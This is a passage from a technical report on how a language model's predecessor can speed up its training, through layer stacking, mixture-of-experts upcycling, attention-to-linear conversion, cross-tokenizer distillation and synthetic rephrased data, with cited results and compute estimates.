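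Adding layers can also preserve the model's output. Each new layer starts as an identity function, which returns its input unchanged, and training can then modify the layer.

Language models need further rules for attention and normalisation. *bert2BERT* (2021) provides these rules and reports saving about 45% of the compute for BERT-base and 47% for a comparable GPT model, starting from models almost half their size. Those savings make training about 1.8 and 1.9 times faster. Samragh and colleagues report that HyperCloning makes training 2 to 4 times faster.

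Later comparisons are much less favourable to widening. In *When is Warmstarting Effective for Scaling Language Models?*, Mallik, Janowski and colleagues (2026) grew language models to up to 1.2 billion parameters. With Net2Net's method, the lead over training from scratch shrank as the runs got longer, and at the largest budgets the models trained from scratch were better. They got better results with a cruder method that multiplies the old weights by 0.4, fills the new positions with zeros and adds noise everywhere. This ruins the predecessor's predictions, but the model recovers them within a few steps and can then move away from the old solution more freely.

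Even this method had limits. It was most reliable when doubling the parameter count, and growing the model beyond some larger factor was no better than training from scratch. The gains were clearest in runs of up to 20 tokens per parameter, whereas the 10-billion-parameter successor used as an example throughout is trained on 2 trillion tokens, or 200 per parameter.

### Stacking copies of the layers

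A simpler way to add depth is to repeat the whole stack of layers, so that a 6-layer model becomes a 24-layer one made of four copies stacked in sequence. This changes the model's output, but it did best in the broadest comparison, *Stacking Your Transformers* (2024), which trained 400-million-parameter models on 10 billion tokens, grew them to 1.1 billion parameters and trained them on another 97.5 billion tokens. The table gives the speed-up over a model trained from scratch with the same total compute, including the compute for the small model.

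| Source of the new weights | Deeper | Wider |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of old weights | +49.1% | −0.7% |
| A learned mapping from old weights | +48.6% | −15.4% |
| Zeros | +46.6% | −17.9% |
| Random values | −25.7% | −13.8% |

In a larger test, a stacked model with 7 billion parameters needed 194 billion tokens to reach the loss that a from-scratch model reached after 300 billion, so the from-scratch model needed 1.55 times as many. With a 410-million-parameter model, this ratio fell from 1.53 at 400 billion tokens to 1.31 at 700 billion, but the number of tokens saved rose slightly, from roughly 140 billion to 165 billion.

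These experiments provide little evidence about starting from a finished predecessor, because the small models had trained on only 10 billion tokens. That training took as much compute as training the 7-billion-parameter model on 2.5 billion tokens, which is too little to explain a saving of 106 billion tokens. The saving may have come from stacked layers making a deep network easier to train, or from less suitable settings in the from-scratch baseline. The runs also stopped before the learning rate had finished falling, and the gap could have changed in that last phase.

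The paper's formula for when to stack also describes a way to start one planned run rather than to reuse last year's model. For a 10-billion-parameter model with the compute for 2 trillion tokens, the recommended point is after the small model has trained on about 14 billion tokens, though this is an extrapolation from models of at most 3 billion parameters.

For a well-trained model, repeating each layer in place (1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3) seems to work better than stacking. Wang, Ding and colleagues (2025) observed in *Beyond Sunk Costs* that the average size of the weights rises through most of a trained network. Stacking breaks this pattern because it puts a copy of the first layer directly after the last one. In their 3-billion-parameter model, the drop at the join was about ten times the usual change between neighbouring layers. Repeating in place keeps the progression smooth. The two methods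 did equally well until the small model had been trained on about 20 tokens per active parameter. Past that point, which any finished predecessor will have well exceeded, repeating in place was better.

### Turning a dense model into a mixture of experts

In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer has several parallel blocks, called experts, and a small router that picks a few of them for each token. Upcycling builds such a model from an ordinary dense one:

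1. Copy the dense model's feed-forward block, the part of each layer that processes tokens separately, once for every expert.
2. Copy the attention weights and everything else unchanged.
3. Give the router random weights and resume training.

All the experts are identical at first, so the router's choices don't affect the output. The experts can then diverge because they receive different tokens.

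Many recent models use a larger number of smaller experts, and initializing these experts from a dense model takes one more step. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) describes cutting the dense block into two halves, copying each half, and duplicating the router's weights. At the start, the router then always picks one copy of each half, and together the two halves reproduce the dense block.

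Developers have used upcycling in released models. Wang and colleagues cite Skywork-MoE and Alibaba's Qwen2 as examples. *Marco-MoE* (2026), which describes a family of open multilingual models, reports that upcycling from a dense model made pretraining converge significantly faster.

### The scaling law for upcycling

Liew, Kato and Takase (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Upcycling Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*, measured how the benefit depends on the training of the dense model. They trained dense models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters and upcycled each into a model with eight experts, two of them active per token. This raises the number of parameters in use by a factor of 1.75 and the total by about 6. The fitted loss is

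L = 16.3 · D₁^(−0.043) · D₂^(−0.085 + 0.0008 · ln D₁) + 8.53 · N₁^(−0.112) + 0.165

where D₁ is the number of tokens the dense model trained on, D₂ is the number after upcycling, and N₁ is the dense model's size. A larger D₁ lowers the loss at the start. But it also enters the exponent on D₂, where it makes the loss fall more slowly from then on. Liew and colleagues suggest that copies of a highly trained block are already close to a good solution, so the experts have difficulty specialising.

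Training the dense model for longer therefore improves the upcycled model only slightly. Training a dense model on ten times as many tokens reduces the data-dependent part of its own loss by 18%, but after 100 billion tokens of upcycled training, it reduces the corresponding part of the upcycled model's loss by only 5%.

The next table converts this into tokens for a dense model with 1 billion parameters. Each entry, calculated from the fitted laws, is the number of tokens a mixture of experts trained from scratch would need to match the upcycled one. Upcycling saves tokens only where the entry is larger than the first number in its row.

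| Tokens after upcycling | Dense model trained on 10 billion | On 100 billion | On 1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 2 billion | 4 billion | 6 billion |
| 10 billion | 9 billion | 16 billion | 29 billion |
| 100 billion | 46 billion | 84 billion | 160 billion |

In the bottom right entry, 1 trillion tokens of dense training save 60 billion tokens of later training. The upcycled model falls behind after about 7 billion tokens of its own training if the dense model was trained on only 10 billion tokens, and after about 50 billion if the dense model was trained on 100 billion. A longer-trained predecessor is still the better starting point in every row, but training it on ten times as many tokens less than doubles the entry.

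The law's typical error on held-out runs was 0.015, enough to change a table entry by about a fifth. The last row and the last two columns are extrapolations, because neither training phase went beyond about 74 billion tokens for a model of this size.

Liew and colleagues reduce the law to a threshold of about 4 billion tokens for this size of model. If both phases are longer than that, training from scratch catches up in fewer tokens than the dense model was trained on. This comparison counts the dense model's training tokens, which makes sense when deciding whether to train one. They found that a developer with no dense model should train the final architecture directly. The threshold doesn't apply to a developer who already owns the predecessor, who needs to compare only the tokens still to come, as the table does.

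These results may explain why earlier findings conflicted. According to Liew and colleagues, the first upcycling study found that a model trained from scratch needed up to 120% of the dense model's tokens to catch up with an upcycled one, whereas the paper on OLMoE, an open mixture-of-experts model, found that less than 100% was enough. The models in the two studies differed in size and length of training.

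Liew and Kato later found the same kind of slowdown in continued pretraining, widening and stacking. In one test, they stacked a 500-million-parameter model to make one with 1 billion parameters. Training the smaller model on 74 billion tokens instead of 9 billion, about eight times as many, lowered the larger model's loss by 0.008 after 148 billion further tokens, but by only 0.004 after 258 billion.

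Their threshold for stacking a 100-billion-parameter model is 13 trillion tokens, while the formula for upcycling a model of that size gives less than half a billion tokens. Both extrapolate from models of at most about 1 billion parameters. Stacking and upcycling are different operations, but the two results differ by a factor of more than 10,000, which is a good reason not to plan a frontier run around either number.

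### Growth at larger scale

Wang and colleagues ran the largest controlled test among these studies, growing one mixture-of-experts model twice during training on a trillion tokens. The model started with 17 billion parameters and trained on about 600 billion tokens. They doubled its layers to reach 35 billion parameters and trained it on 300 billion more tokens, then doubled its experts to reach 70 billion parameters and trained it on the last 100 billion. The final model averaged 64.2 on a set of benchmarks, 6.2 points (10.6%) higher than a model trained from scratch with the same compute as the two later phases.

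That baseline got no extra compute to match what was spent on the first 600 billion tokens. This is fair for a developer who already has the small model, but the result depends on the size of the new budget. In a smaller series of tests, Wang and colleagues took checkpoints of a 3-billion-parameter model, doubled the number of layers in each and gave them all the same additional compute. The best grown model scored 49.0, compared with 38.8 for a model trained from scratch. The checkpoint it started from had already scored 46.4, so most of the lead came from the earlier training. By their figures, the additional compute was only about a fifth of what that checkpoint had used. A successor normally gets several times its predecessor's compute, which gives a from-scratch model much more training in which to catch up. When Wang and colleagues held total compute equal instead, grown and from-scratch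 models performed about equally well.

Other large models provide weaker evidence. FLM-101B, with 101 billion parameters, was grown during training, but according to *Stacking Your Transformers*, its developers didn't train a model from scratch for comparison. Mallik and colleagues say growth is largely absent from production pipelines.

### Signs of trouble, and when to start fresh

When copied parts stay identical, the larger model learns about as fast as the small one would have, and its loss levels off near the same value. Training the predecessor a little longer gives a loss curve for comparison. The loss can miss milder cases, so an auditor can also measure directly whether the experts' weights are moving apart. Wang and colleagues copied experts with and without 1% noise and got similar losses, but the model with noise scored about 1 point higher on benchmarks. More noise did harm.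 Liew and colleagues saw no benefit from noise when upcycling a dense model, where the random router already separates the copies. *SPRI* (2026) argues that unstructured noise can damage what the model has learned, and instead uses the structure of the original weights to make the experts differ.

A jump in loss at the start is normal if the learning rate has gone back up or the method does not preserve the output, but it should disappear early in the run. If the loss stays above the predecessor's final value, the new learning rate may be too high or the weights may have loaded incorrectly. Lowering the rate until the jump disappears is a mistake, since Liew and Kato found that a low rate gave worse final results for stacking too. In Wang and colleagues' tests, the benefit of training the base longer levelled off once the base's learning rate had started to fall, which is another reason to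 keep an earlier checkpoint. Liew and Kato also found larger gradients when they reused longer-trained models, which may be an early sign that the old weights are hard to improve.

As the gains fade, the two models' training curves converge. The grown model starts far ahead, but the from-scratch model improves faster and may overtake it. A comparison that stops early, or before both learning rates have come down, will not show this. Trials should therefore use the number of tokens per parameter planned for the full run, even if the models are tiny.

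The last problem is that reusing the predecessor's weights limits the successor's design. Stacking keeps the predecessor's width, attention design and vocabulary, and widening works best when the new sizes suit the old ones. The grown model's curve does not show this limitation, and neither does a comparison with a baseline that has the same old design. A fair baseline is a from-scratch model with the best design now available. If a new attention mechanism alone let that model reach the same loss with 1.3 times less compute, it would cancel the whole advantage that stacking had at 700 billion tokens.

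Reusing weights therefore makes the most sense when the successor is modestly larger, its training run is short and its design is unchanged. A new flagship usually has a much larger budget and several architectural changes, both of which favour training from scratch.

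## Carrying knowledge into a different architecture or tokenizer

New designs are an important source of software progress, and changing the design rules out only some kinds of help from the predecessor. The table starts with the kind of help that has the strictest requirements.

| What the predecessor supplies | What has to match | What to do if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The shape and role of each copied part | Copy the parts that fit and train replacements for the rest |
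| Output probabilities | The vocabulary | Align the two tokenizers, which loses information |
| Internal representations | Only their size | Train a projection, a small network that translates one model's numbers into the other's |
| Text | Nothing | Not needed |

Late-to-Early Training (LET) uses only interpolation. *Data Efficient Any Transformer-to-Mamba Distillation via Attention Bridge* (2025) trains a projection between Transformers and Mamba, which process text quite differently.

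The predecessor's weights are more useful than their place in the table suggests, because few new designs change every component. For example, replacing a transformer's attention layers leaves its embeddings and feed-forward blocks intact. Researchers have studied this case most, because attention takes a lot of compute on long texts.

### What replaces attention

For each token, an attention layer computes a query q, a key k and a value v, each a list of numbers. Leaving out a scaling constant, its output at position t is

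output_t = Σ_i exp(q_t · k_i) · v_i / Σ_i exp(q_t · k_i)

where the sums run over all tokens up to t. The model has to store every key and value, so its memory grows with the text. Linear attention replaces exp(q · k) with φ(q) · φ(k), where φ is a function applied to each list separately. The layer can then add up the past in a table of fixed size, called the state:

S_t = S_(t−1) + v_t φ(k_t)ᵀ, output_t = S_t φ(q_t)

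State-space models such as Mamba-2 work in much the same way, but shrink the old state at each step so old information fades. Gated DeltaNet also partly erases the value stored under a key before writing a new one.

If each key and each value has 128 numbers, the state has 128 × 128 = 16,384 numbers, as many as the keys and values of 64 tokens. After 32,768 tokens, ordinary attention stores 512 times as much. The state saves memory by letting entries overlap. Suppose keys have two numbers and values have one. Storing 5 under the key (1, 0) and 9 under (0, 1) gives the state (5, 9), and the query (1, 0) returns 5. Storing 10 under a third key, (0.6, 0.8), changes the state to (11, 17), and the same query now returns 11. Ordinary attention stores all three values separately and can learn to give nearly all the weight to the right one.

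### Converting a transformer step by step

Bick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers to SSMs*, converted Phi-1.5, a transformer with 1.3 billion parameters, into a variant of Mamba-2. Their method, MOHAWK, has the same main steps as most later ones:

1. **Copy what maps across.** The embeddings, feed-forward blocks and output layer transfer unchanged. The weights that compute queries, keys and values also have counterparts in the new layer. Parts with no counterpart, such as gates, start at settings that have no effect.
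2. **Match the mixing.** An attention layer in effect multiplies the text by a table of weights, which gives the influence of each token on each later one. The new layer has a similar table. Train it to resemble the teacher's (80 million tokens).
3. **Match the hidden states.** Give each new layer the same input as the attention layer it replaces, and train it to produce the same output (160 million tokens).
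4. **Distil end to end.** Train the whole student to match the teacher's next-token probabilities (2.76 billion tokens).

In a test with 5 billion tokens in total, copying and end-to-end distillation alone gave an average of 54.5 on six short benchmarks. Adding step 3 raised this to 62.3, and adding step 2 as well raised it to 62.7. The teacher scored 64.9. Step 2 may not be worth including. Goldstein, Alcaide and colleagues (2025), in *RADLADS*, tried a similar step and found that it neither saved time nor improved the final loss. Without step 3, though, their loss levelled off at a higher value, even with longer training.

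As a control, Bick and colleagues reset the attention layers in a copy of Phi-1.5 and retrained them by the same method. This copy recovered the teacher's 64.9, so the remaining gap of about two points probably comes from the new architecture rather than the procedure.

Copying the attention weights also matters. In *The Mamba in the Llama* (Wang, Paliotta and colleagues, 2024), a model that kept half its attention layers scored 48.0 on MMLU when the replacement layers started from copied weights, and 26.2 when they started from random weights. Guessing would score about 25. Goldstein and colleagues found a much smaller loss from random weights, probably because their method matches hidden states first and the method in *The Mamba in the Llama* does not.

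Copying does not determine some of the new layer's settings, such as how quickly it should forget. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taylor-Calibrate*, estimate these from the teacher's attention patterns, because after a poor start some training tokens go to repairing it. *Attention to Mamba* (2026) instead converts the teacher's attention to linear attention first, then uses the result as the starting point for Mamba.

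### How few tokens conversion takes

Later projects vary in how much attention they keep. *LoLCATs* (2024) combines linear attention with ordinary attention over a short window of recent tokens. *Priming* (Chattopadhyay, Nunez and colleagues, 2026) converts half the layers of a transformer. *On-Policy Attention Linearization* (Raje, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) converts three quarters with a method called OPAL. The MMLU scores below come from a comparison by Goldstein and colleagues. The shares for Llama assume its pretraining used about 15 trillion tokens.

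| Method | Original transformer | Tokens for conversion | Share of original pretraining | Converted model against original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOHAWK | Phi-1.5, 1.3 billion parameters | 3 billion | 2% | MMLU 24.2 against 41.8 |
| The Mamba in the Llama, half of attention kept | Llama 3, 8 billion | 20 billion | 0.1% | MMLU 55.7 against 63.9 |
| LoLCATs | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 40 million | 0.0003% | MMLU 54.9 against 66.1 |
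| RADLADS | Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 350 to 700 million | Under 0.005% | MMLU 68.2 against 71.7 |
| Priming | Qwen3, 32 billion | Under 180 billion | Under 0.5% | 3.8 points higher on reasoning tests |
| OPAL | Qwen3, 4 billion | 3 billion | 0.008% | Mathematics 67.6 against 81.1 |

Conversion is cheap. Goldstein and colleagues converted a 72-billion-parameter model for less than $2,000. But the shares cover only the added training, not the pretraining of the original model.

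The first row also shows how much the results depend on the choice of test. On MOHAWK's six benchmarks, which mostly test common sense, the finished student scored 2.3 points below its teacher (62.6 against 64.9). On MMLU, which was not one of the six, the student did no better than guessing.

### Why short benchmarks miss the damage

*Sliding-window beats linear attention* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, Cameron and colleagues, 2026) compares converted models with a much simpler alternative, which is to use the original transformers without further training but let each token attend only to the first four tokens and the 60 most recent ones. The first few tokens are kept because transformers tend to put unneeded attention on them and fail badly without them. These restricted models kept 99% of the originals' average on six short benchmarks and 93% of their MMLU scores, as much as the best conversions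 or more.

One of the 11 models, QwQ-32B, has identical scores with and without the window on all six tests, so the window was probably not active in that run. Leaving this model out lowers the MMLU figure only to about 92.5%. If a transformer can lose nearly all its direct access to earlier text and keep its benchmark score, a high score provides little information about the layers that replaced attention.

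Longer tasks separate the models. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and its RADLADS conversion.

| Test | Original | RADLADS conversion | Original, 64-token window | Original, 512-token window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 75.6 | 29.6 | 0.0 | 41.7 |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 64.0 | 45.1 | 12.8 | 39.6 |
| RULER (retrieval from long text) | 98.6 | 10.9 | 4.0 | 22.7 |
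| BABILong, 16,000 tokens (reasoning over scattered facts) | 61.0 | 45.2 | 32.7 | 44.2 |

The converted model does much worse than the original on all four. It does better than the wider window on two and worse on the other two, though that window uses more memory than the converted model's state.

Models that add a window to linear attention are harder to judge, because their performance may come from the window. Benfeghoul, Delgado and colleagues (2025), in *Untangling Component Imbalance in Hybrid Linear Attention Conversion Methods*, found that such models rely almost entirely on the window and bypass the linear part. Consistent with this, a version of LoLCATs with linear attention alone scored 23.8 on MMLU in Goldstein and colleagues' comparison, slightly worse than guessing. An auditor can check for this problem by switching the window off.

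### Keeping some attention

Chattopadhyay and colleagues explain why some layers convert badly. For any point in a text, one block of the attention table connects the tokens before that point to the tokens after it. The rank of this block is the number of independent patterns it contains. A layer with an n-dimensional state can only reproduce blocks of rank n or less, because everything from the past has to pass through the state. Attention has no such limit, so an attention layer that retrieves arbitrary facts from far back is harder to replace than one that attends mostly to nearby tokens.

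The rank is impractical to compute, so they instead restrict one layer at a time to a 2,048-token window, measure how much the model's performance on long-context tasks drops, and keep attention in the layers where the drop is largest. Choosing layers this way improved the converted model's long-context score by 30% compared with spacing the attention layers evenly.

Raje and colleagues keep every fourth attention layer. In the last stage of training, they have the student generate its own answers and train it to match the teacher's probabilities for every token. Ordinary distillation uses fixed text, so it does not train the student to recover from its own mistakes. In a linear layer, a mistake also enters the state and affects everything that follows. The student's answers start at 512 tokens and double in length whenever progress stalls, up to 32,000.

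After 400 million tokens of this training, the Qwen3 student solved 33.3% of problems from AIME 2024, a hard mathematics competition. The same student trained on the same number of tokens of fixed text solved about 17%, whether the text came from a dataset or from the teacher. Token counts understate the compute the new method needs, since the student also has to generate the text. After 2 billion tokens, the student trained with the new method reached 52.5%, compared with the teacher's 73.8%. On common-sense tests, its score was only 87% of the teacher's.

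On retrieval from up to 32,000 tokens, the Qwen3 student matched its teacher, scoring nearly 100%. The best earlier conversion that Raje and colleagues tested kept 68% of its teacher's accuracy, and the purely linear ones scored below 1%. However, OPAL's training included synthetic retrieval tasks much like the test. This training seems to have helped, since a second student, based on the model MiMo-7B, scored 100% on one such test at 32,000 tokens while its teacher scored 76%. The result shows that a model with a quarter of its attention layers can learn retrieval, but doesn't establish whether it would retain that ability after conversion without training on similar tasks.

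Models trained from scratch can also have weak recall, so conversion isn't the only cause. *A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention* (2025) covers 72 models trained from scratch, with up to 1.3 billion parameters. Language modelling hardly depended on the share of attention layers, but recall improved as the share rose, especially beyond one layer in four. Recall-focused training can make up some of the difference. In *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention* (2026), it gave four kinds of linear layer a lower loss than an ordinarily trained transformer when the information was at least 512 tokens back, though they remained worse at shorter distances. Because the transformer did not get this training, the comparison shows only that linear layers can recall more than usual, not that they match attention under equal conditions.

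### Can the converted model pass its teacher?

Priming's 32-billion-parameter model beat the original Qwen3 by 3.8 points on reasoning tests. But when Chattopadhyay and colleagues gave the original transformer the same further training, the two models scored within about 1% of each other, so the gain came from the training, not the architecture. Few other studies include this control, so a converted model that beats its teacher may just have had more or better training. The advantage of Priming's converted model is that it needs about half the memory and generates long texts up to 2.3 times as fast.

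Conversion can also remove behaviour that a developer wants to keep. *Hybrid Linear Attention Done Right* (2026) warns that training on web text may weaken what the model learned after pretraining, including instruction-following and alignment. A developer should therefore repeat the later training stages and safety tests after conversion rather than rely on the original model's scores.

### Does conversion show what a new architecture can do?

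Converted models often beat models of the same type trained from scratch. Phi-Mamba, the finished MOHAWK model, averaged 62.6, while a Mamba-2 model trained from scratch averaged 59.6. The Mamba-2 model was trained on 315 billion tokens, about 100 times as many as the conversion used. But Phi-Mamba's teacher, Phi-1.5, had trained on different data, and Phi-Mamba inherited both the strengths and the weaknesses of that training. On LAMBADA, the last-word test, Phi-Mamba scored 50.1 and Phi-1.5 scored 53.4, while the Mamba-2 model scored 65.7.

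At 8 billion parameters, a converted Llama 3 that kept half its attention layers averaged 63.8 on ten tests, compared with 59.6 for an Nvidia hybrid trained from scratch on about 3.5 trillion tokens. Llama 3 had been trained on about four times as much text. Falcon Mamba, trained from scratch on more than 5 trillion tokens, had a higher MMLU score than any of the converted Llama 3 models in the same comparison. None of these results separate the effect of conversion from the effect of the teacher's data. A fair test would require training the new architecture from scratch on the teacher's data, which none of these projects did.

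Conversion also favours designs that can easily imitate the teacher. Goldstein and colleagues found that some components that seem important in pretraining had little or no effect in conversion. They suggest that the conversion run is too short for the student to learn to use mechanisms the teacher lacked. Bick and colleagues removed a normalisation step and an activation function that help Mamba-2 when it trains from scratch, because their student did not need them.

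The teacher's design can also make the conversion harder. Qwen3 shares keys and values among groups of attention heads. This does little harm in a transformer, which stores the whole history, but in the converted layers it makes the states of the heads in a group too similar. Chattopadhyay and colleagues had to add a small learned projection to make them differ.

Conversion is still useful for screening designs because it avoids pretraining a large model for each one. Chattopadhyay and colleagues used it to compare several replacement layers under identical conditions. Jet-Nemotron's developers (2025), cited in *LLMForge* (2026), call their approach post neural architecture search. In the Priming tests, every state-space layer beat a sliding window by at least 5.5% on long-context tasks, even when the window used two to four times the memory. This seems to contradict Jolicoeur-Martineau and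 colleagues, but they compared untrained windows with purely linear or linear-plus-window models, most of them converted with little training. Linear layers seem to need both substantial training and some remaining attention layers to outperform a window.

### How much would a successor save?

None of these converted models is much larger than the transformer it came from. The experiments show that a developer can move an existing model into a new architecture, but this is closer to compressing a model than to training its successor. A larger successor would also need one of the growth methods from the previous section, and these projects did not test conversion and growth together.

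As with an early teacher, even a conversion that required no compute would save at most the training that the successor would need to reach its predecessor's level alone (5 to 20% of the run in the earlier estimates), unless the converted model also learned faster afterwards. Experience with upcycling suggests that inherited weights may instead slow later learning. If the new architecture is more efficient, the saving will be smaller, because a model trained from scratch will reach the predecessor's level sooner. Conversion is therefore most valuable when the developer wants a cheaper version of its existing model.

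### When the tokenizers differ

A new tokenizer causes a different problem, because the two models no longer predict the same units. Suppose the boat phrase continues with "shoreline". The teacher splits the word into "shore" and "line", and the student splits it into "sho" and "reline". The teacher gives "shore" a probability of 0.6 and then "line" a probability of 0.2. The student has neither token, so it produces no probabilities to compare with them. Its second prediction also follows "sho" instead of "shore".

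*Towards Cross-Tokenizer Distillation* (2024) introduced universal logit distillation, which does not need a shared vocabulary. According to *Cross-Tokenizer On-Policy Distillation via Byte-Prefix Marginalization* (2026), the method sorts each model's probabilities from highest to lowest and compares them rank by rank, ignoring which token each one belongs to. In the original boat example, the teacher's sorted probabilities are 0.60, 0.30, 0.09 and 0.01. A student that gave 0.60 to "spoon" and 0.01 to "shore" could match them perfectly. The method therefore teaches the student how certain to be, and the student has to learn which tokens to predict from the corpus. *Multi-Level Optimal Transport for Universal Cross-Tokenizer Knowledge Distillation on Language Models* (2024) uses one ranking for a whole sequence instead of one for each token, which makes the matching more consistent.

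*Universal Cross-Tokenizer Distillation via Approximate Likelihood Matching* (2025) compares the two models' probabilities for stretches of text that begin and end at token boundaries in both. For "shoreline", the teacher's probability is 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12. If the student gives "sho" 0.3 and "reline" 0.5, its probability is 0.15. The loss treats the word as a yes-or-no event and pushes 0.15 towards 0.12. The comparison is meaningful even if the student reads single bytes. But the student gets only one number, while ordinary distillation provides a full distribution. It learns that "shoreline" should be a little less likely, but not whether "dock" or "spoon" should become more likely.

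The published results are modest. *Cross-Tokenizer Likelihood Scoring Algorithms for Language Model Distillation* (2025) distilled a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, which scored 88.4 on GSM8K, into a 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, which scored 52.3 before distillation.

| Training method | Student's score on GSM8K |
|---|---|
| Before training | 52.3 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 47.9 |
| Universal logit distillation | 47.1 |
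| Both together | 48.2 |
| Learned projection into a shared space | 51.5 |

All four methods left the student worse than it started. Ordinary fine-tuning did too, so the training data was probably part of the problem. But universal logit distillation scored only 0.3 points higher than ordinary fine-tuning, despite using a far stronger teacher. Approximate likelihood matching reportedly outperformed earlier methods in a similar test. These experiments fine-tuned finished models, so they are weak evidence about pretraining, where the student sees far more varied text.

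If the successor uses a new tokenizer, the developer may do better to convert the predecessor to that tokenizer first. *Universal Cross-Tokenizer Distillation* also treats a change of tokenizer as self-distillation, in which the original model teaches a copy that uses the new vocabulary. The developer could then use the copy as an ordinary teacher and train the successor on its full distributions throughout the run. The copy will lose some accuracy, which the developer can measure in bits per byte on held-out text before deciding whether it is good enough to teach.

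## Training on text the predecessor writes or rewrites

A successor can train on text its predecessor wrote or rewrote even if the two models have completely different architectures and tokenizers. The predecessor can supply or improve text in four ways.

| Use of the predecessor | What it produces | Where the facts come from |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing | An existing page in a new form, such as questions and answers | The page |
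| Writing from a prompt | A new textbook chapter or story on a given topic | The model's weights |
| Solving problems | Worked solutions that have passed a check | The model, with most errors filtered out |
| Grading | A score for each existing page, so the developer can keep the best | The page |

Developers first had models write text from prompts. According to *BeyondWeb* (2025), a report by the data company DatologyAI, Microsoft's early Phi models trained partly on such text and beat models up to ten times their size. But the method needed an expensive generator and reproduced its gaps and errors. *Rephrasing the Web* (Maini and colleagues, 2024) showed that a smaller model could rewrite web pages instead, which made pretraining more than three times as fast. By 2025 rephrasing was the dominant approach, and DatologyAI lists Kimi K2, Grok and GPT-5 among the models that used it or benefited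 from it. According to the summary of the Phi-4 report in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025), Microsoft found that synthetic text particularly helped reasoning in long runs, but acknowledged weaker factual grounding and a higher risk of invented facts.

### Building a dataset step by step

Su, Kong and colleagues (2024), in *Nemotron-CC*, describe how Nvidia turned a public web crawl into a training set of 6.3 trillion tokens:

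1. **Collect.** Extract the text from 99 snapshots of the crawl, keep the English pages and remove duplicates. This left 4.4 trillion tokens.
2. **Grade.** Have two large models score 460,000 pages for educational value, and train small classifiers to reproduce the scores. Run these and one existing classifier over the whole crawl.
3. **Rewrite.** Use a 12-billion-parameter model to rewrite the worst pages in the style of Wikipedia. From the best pages, also produce question-and-answer pairs, condensed versions and lists of facts. Split long pages first, because the model oversimplifies long inputs.
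4. **Filter.** Discard unfinished or very short outputs and strip stock openings such as "Here is a paraphrased version".
5. **Mix.** Combine the 1.9 trillion synthetic tokens with the original text.
6. **Measure.** Train identical models on different mixtures and compare them.

Su and colleagues did not check whether the rewritten text was faithful to its source. The pipeline in *Kimi K2* (2025), a report from the Chinese lab Moonshot, checks this by comparing the meaning of each rewritten passage with that of the original.

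Grading text is the most compute-efficient way to use a large model. If the 460,000 pages averaged 1,000 tokens, scoring them with Nvidia's 340-billion-parameter model took about 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, and the small classifiers graded the remaining pages. Together, three classifiers marked 25% of the text as high quality, compared with 8% and 11% for two earlier classifiers. Models trained on the larger selection did slightly better on benchmarks, so the main gain was having more good text.

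### What the text costs

Writing a token takes about 2 FLOP per parameter, the same as a teacher's forward pass. A predecessor that uses 100 billion parameters per token and writes 1 trillion tokens therefore needs

2 × 10¹¹ × 10¹² = 2 × 10²³ FLOP.

Training a successor with 300 billion active parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so generating the text adds about 1% to the compute. In general, if a share s of the training tokens is synthetic and the successor trains on each one once, the overhead is s · N_G / (3N_S), where N_G and N_S are the active parameters of the generator and the successor.

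The actual computing requirement is higher, because the generator also has to read each source document, some of its output is discarded, and a model that reasons before answering may write many tokens for each one the developer keeps. But the largest difference is probably in chip time. In training, a model processes a whole passage at once, whereas a generator writes one token at a time, which leaves much of the chip idle.

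*How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) reports that generating FinePhrase, a dataset of 486 billion tokens written by a 1.7-billion-parameter model, took about 14,700 hours on Nvidia H100 chips. REWIRE, an earlier dataset of 400 billion tokens written by a 70-billion-parameter model, took about 352,000 hours. At an estimated 2 FLOP per parameter per token, both used only 3 to 5% of the chips' peak capacity, while large training runs often reach 30 to 40%. At those rates, writing that takes 1% of the successor's training FLOP would take around 10% as much chip time as the training. If three quarters of the output were discarded, producing the same amount of usable text would take around 40%. *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, an article in the AI news outlet Transformer, cites some guesses that data generation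 takes around 20% of AI companies' compute, though this probably includes data for later stages of training.

Little of this has to add to calendar time, because the predecessor can write or rewrite the text before the successor's run begins, just as it can store probabilities in advance.

### How much faster the successor learns

In the largest study of training speed, Kang and colleagues trained more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens, and measured loss on 14 kinds of English text from the Pile and on Wikipedia articles. A 7-billion-parameter model generated the synthetic text. At the larger data budgets, students trained on one third rephrased text and two thirds ordinary web text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than students trained on web text alone.

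This factor counts only training tokens, so it leaves out the compute used to generate the text. By the formula above, writing a third of the tokens adds 78% to the compute needed to train a 1-billion-parameter student, which reduces the speed-up to between 3 and 6. The correction would be negligible for a successor much larger than the generator. The baseline is a more serious problem because it was unfiltered web text. No developer would train a flagship model on that, and filtering alone might have given much of the same benefit.

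The table shows how much the results depend on the comparison.

| Study | Student | Compared with | Result with synthetic text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kang and colleagues | 1 billion parameters, up to 200 billion tokens | Unfiltered web text | Equal loss with 5 to 10 times fewer tokens |
| *BeyondWeb* | 8 billion, 180 billion tokens | Lightly filtered web text | Equal benchmark average with 7.7 times fewer tokens |
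| *BeyondWeb* | 8 billion, 180 billion tokens | A mix with Nvidia's synthetic text | Equal benchmark average with 2.7 times fewer tokens |
| Su and colleagues | 8 billion, 1 trillion tokens | More repeats of the best pages | Benchmark average 0.9 points higher |
| Niklaus and colleagues | 1.2 billion, 21 billion tokens | DCLM, a carefully filtered web collection | Benchmark average 1.5 points higher with the best format tested on the default generator |

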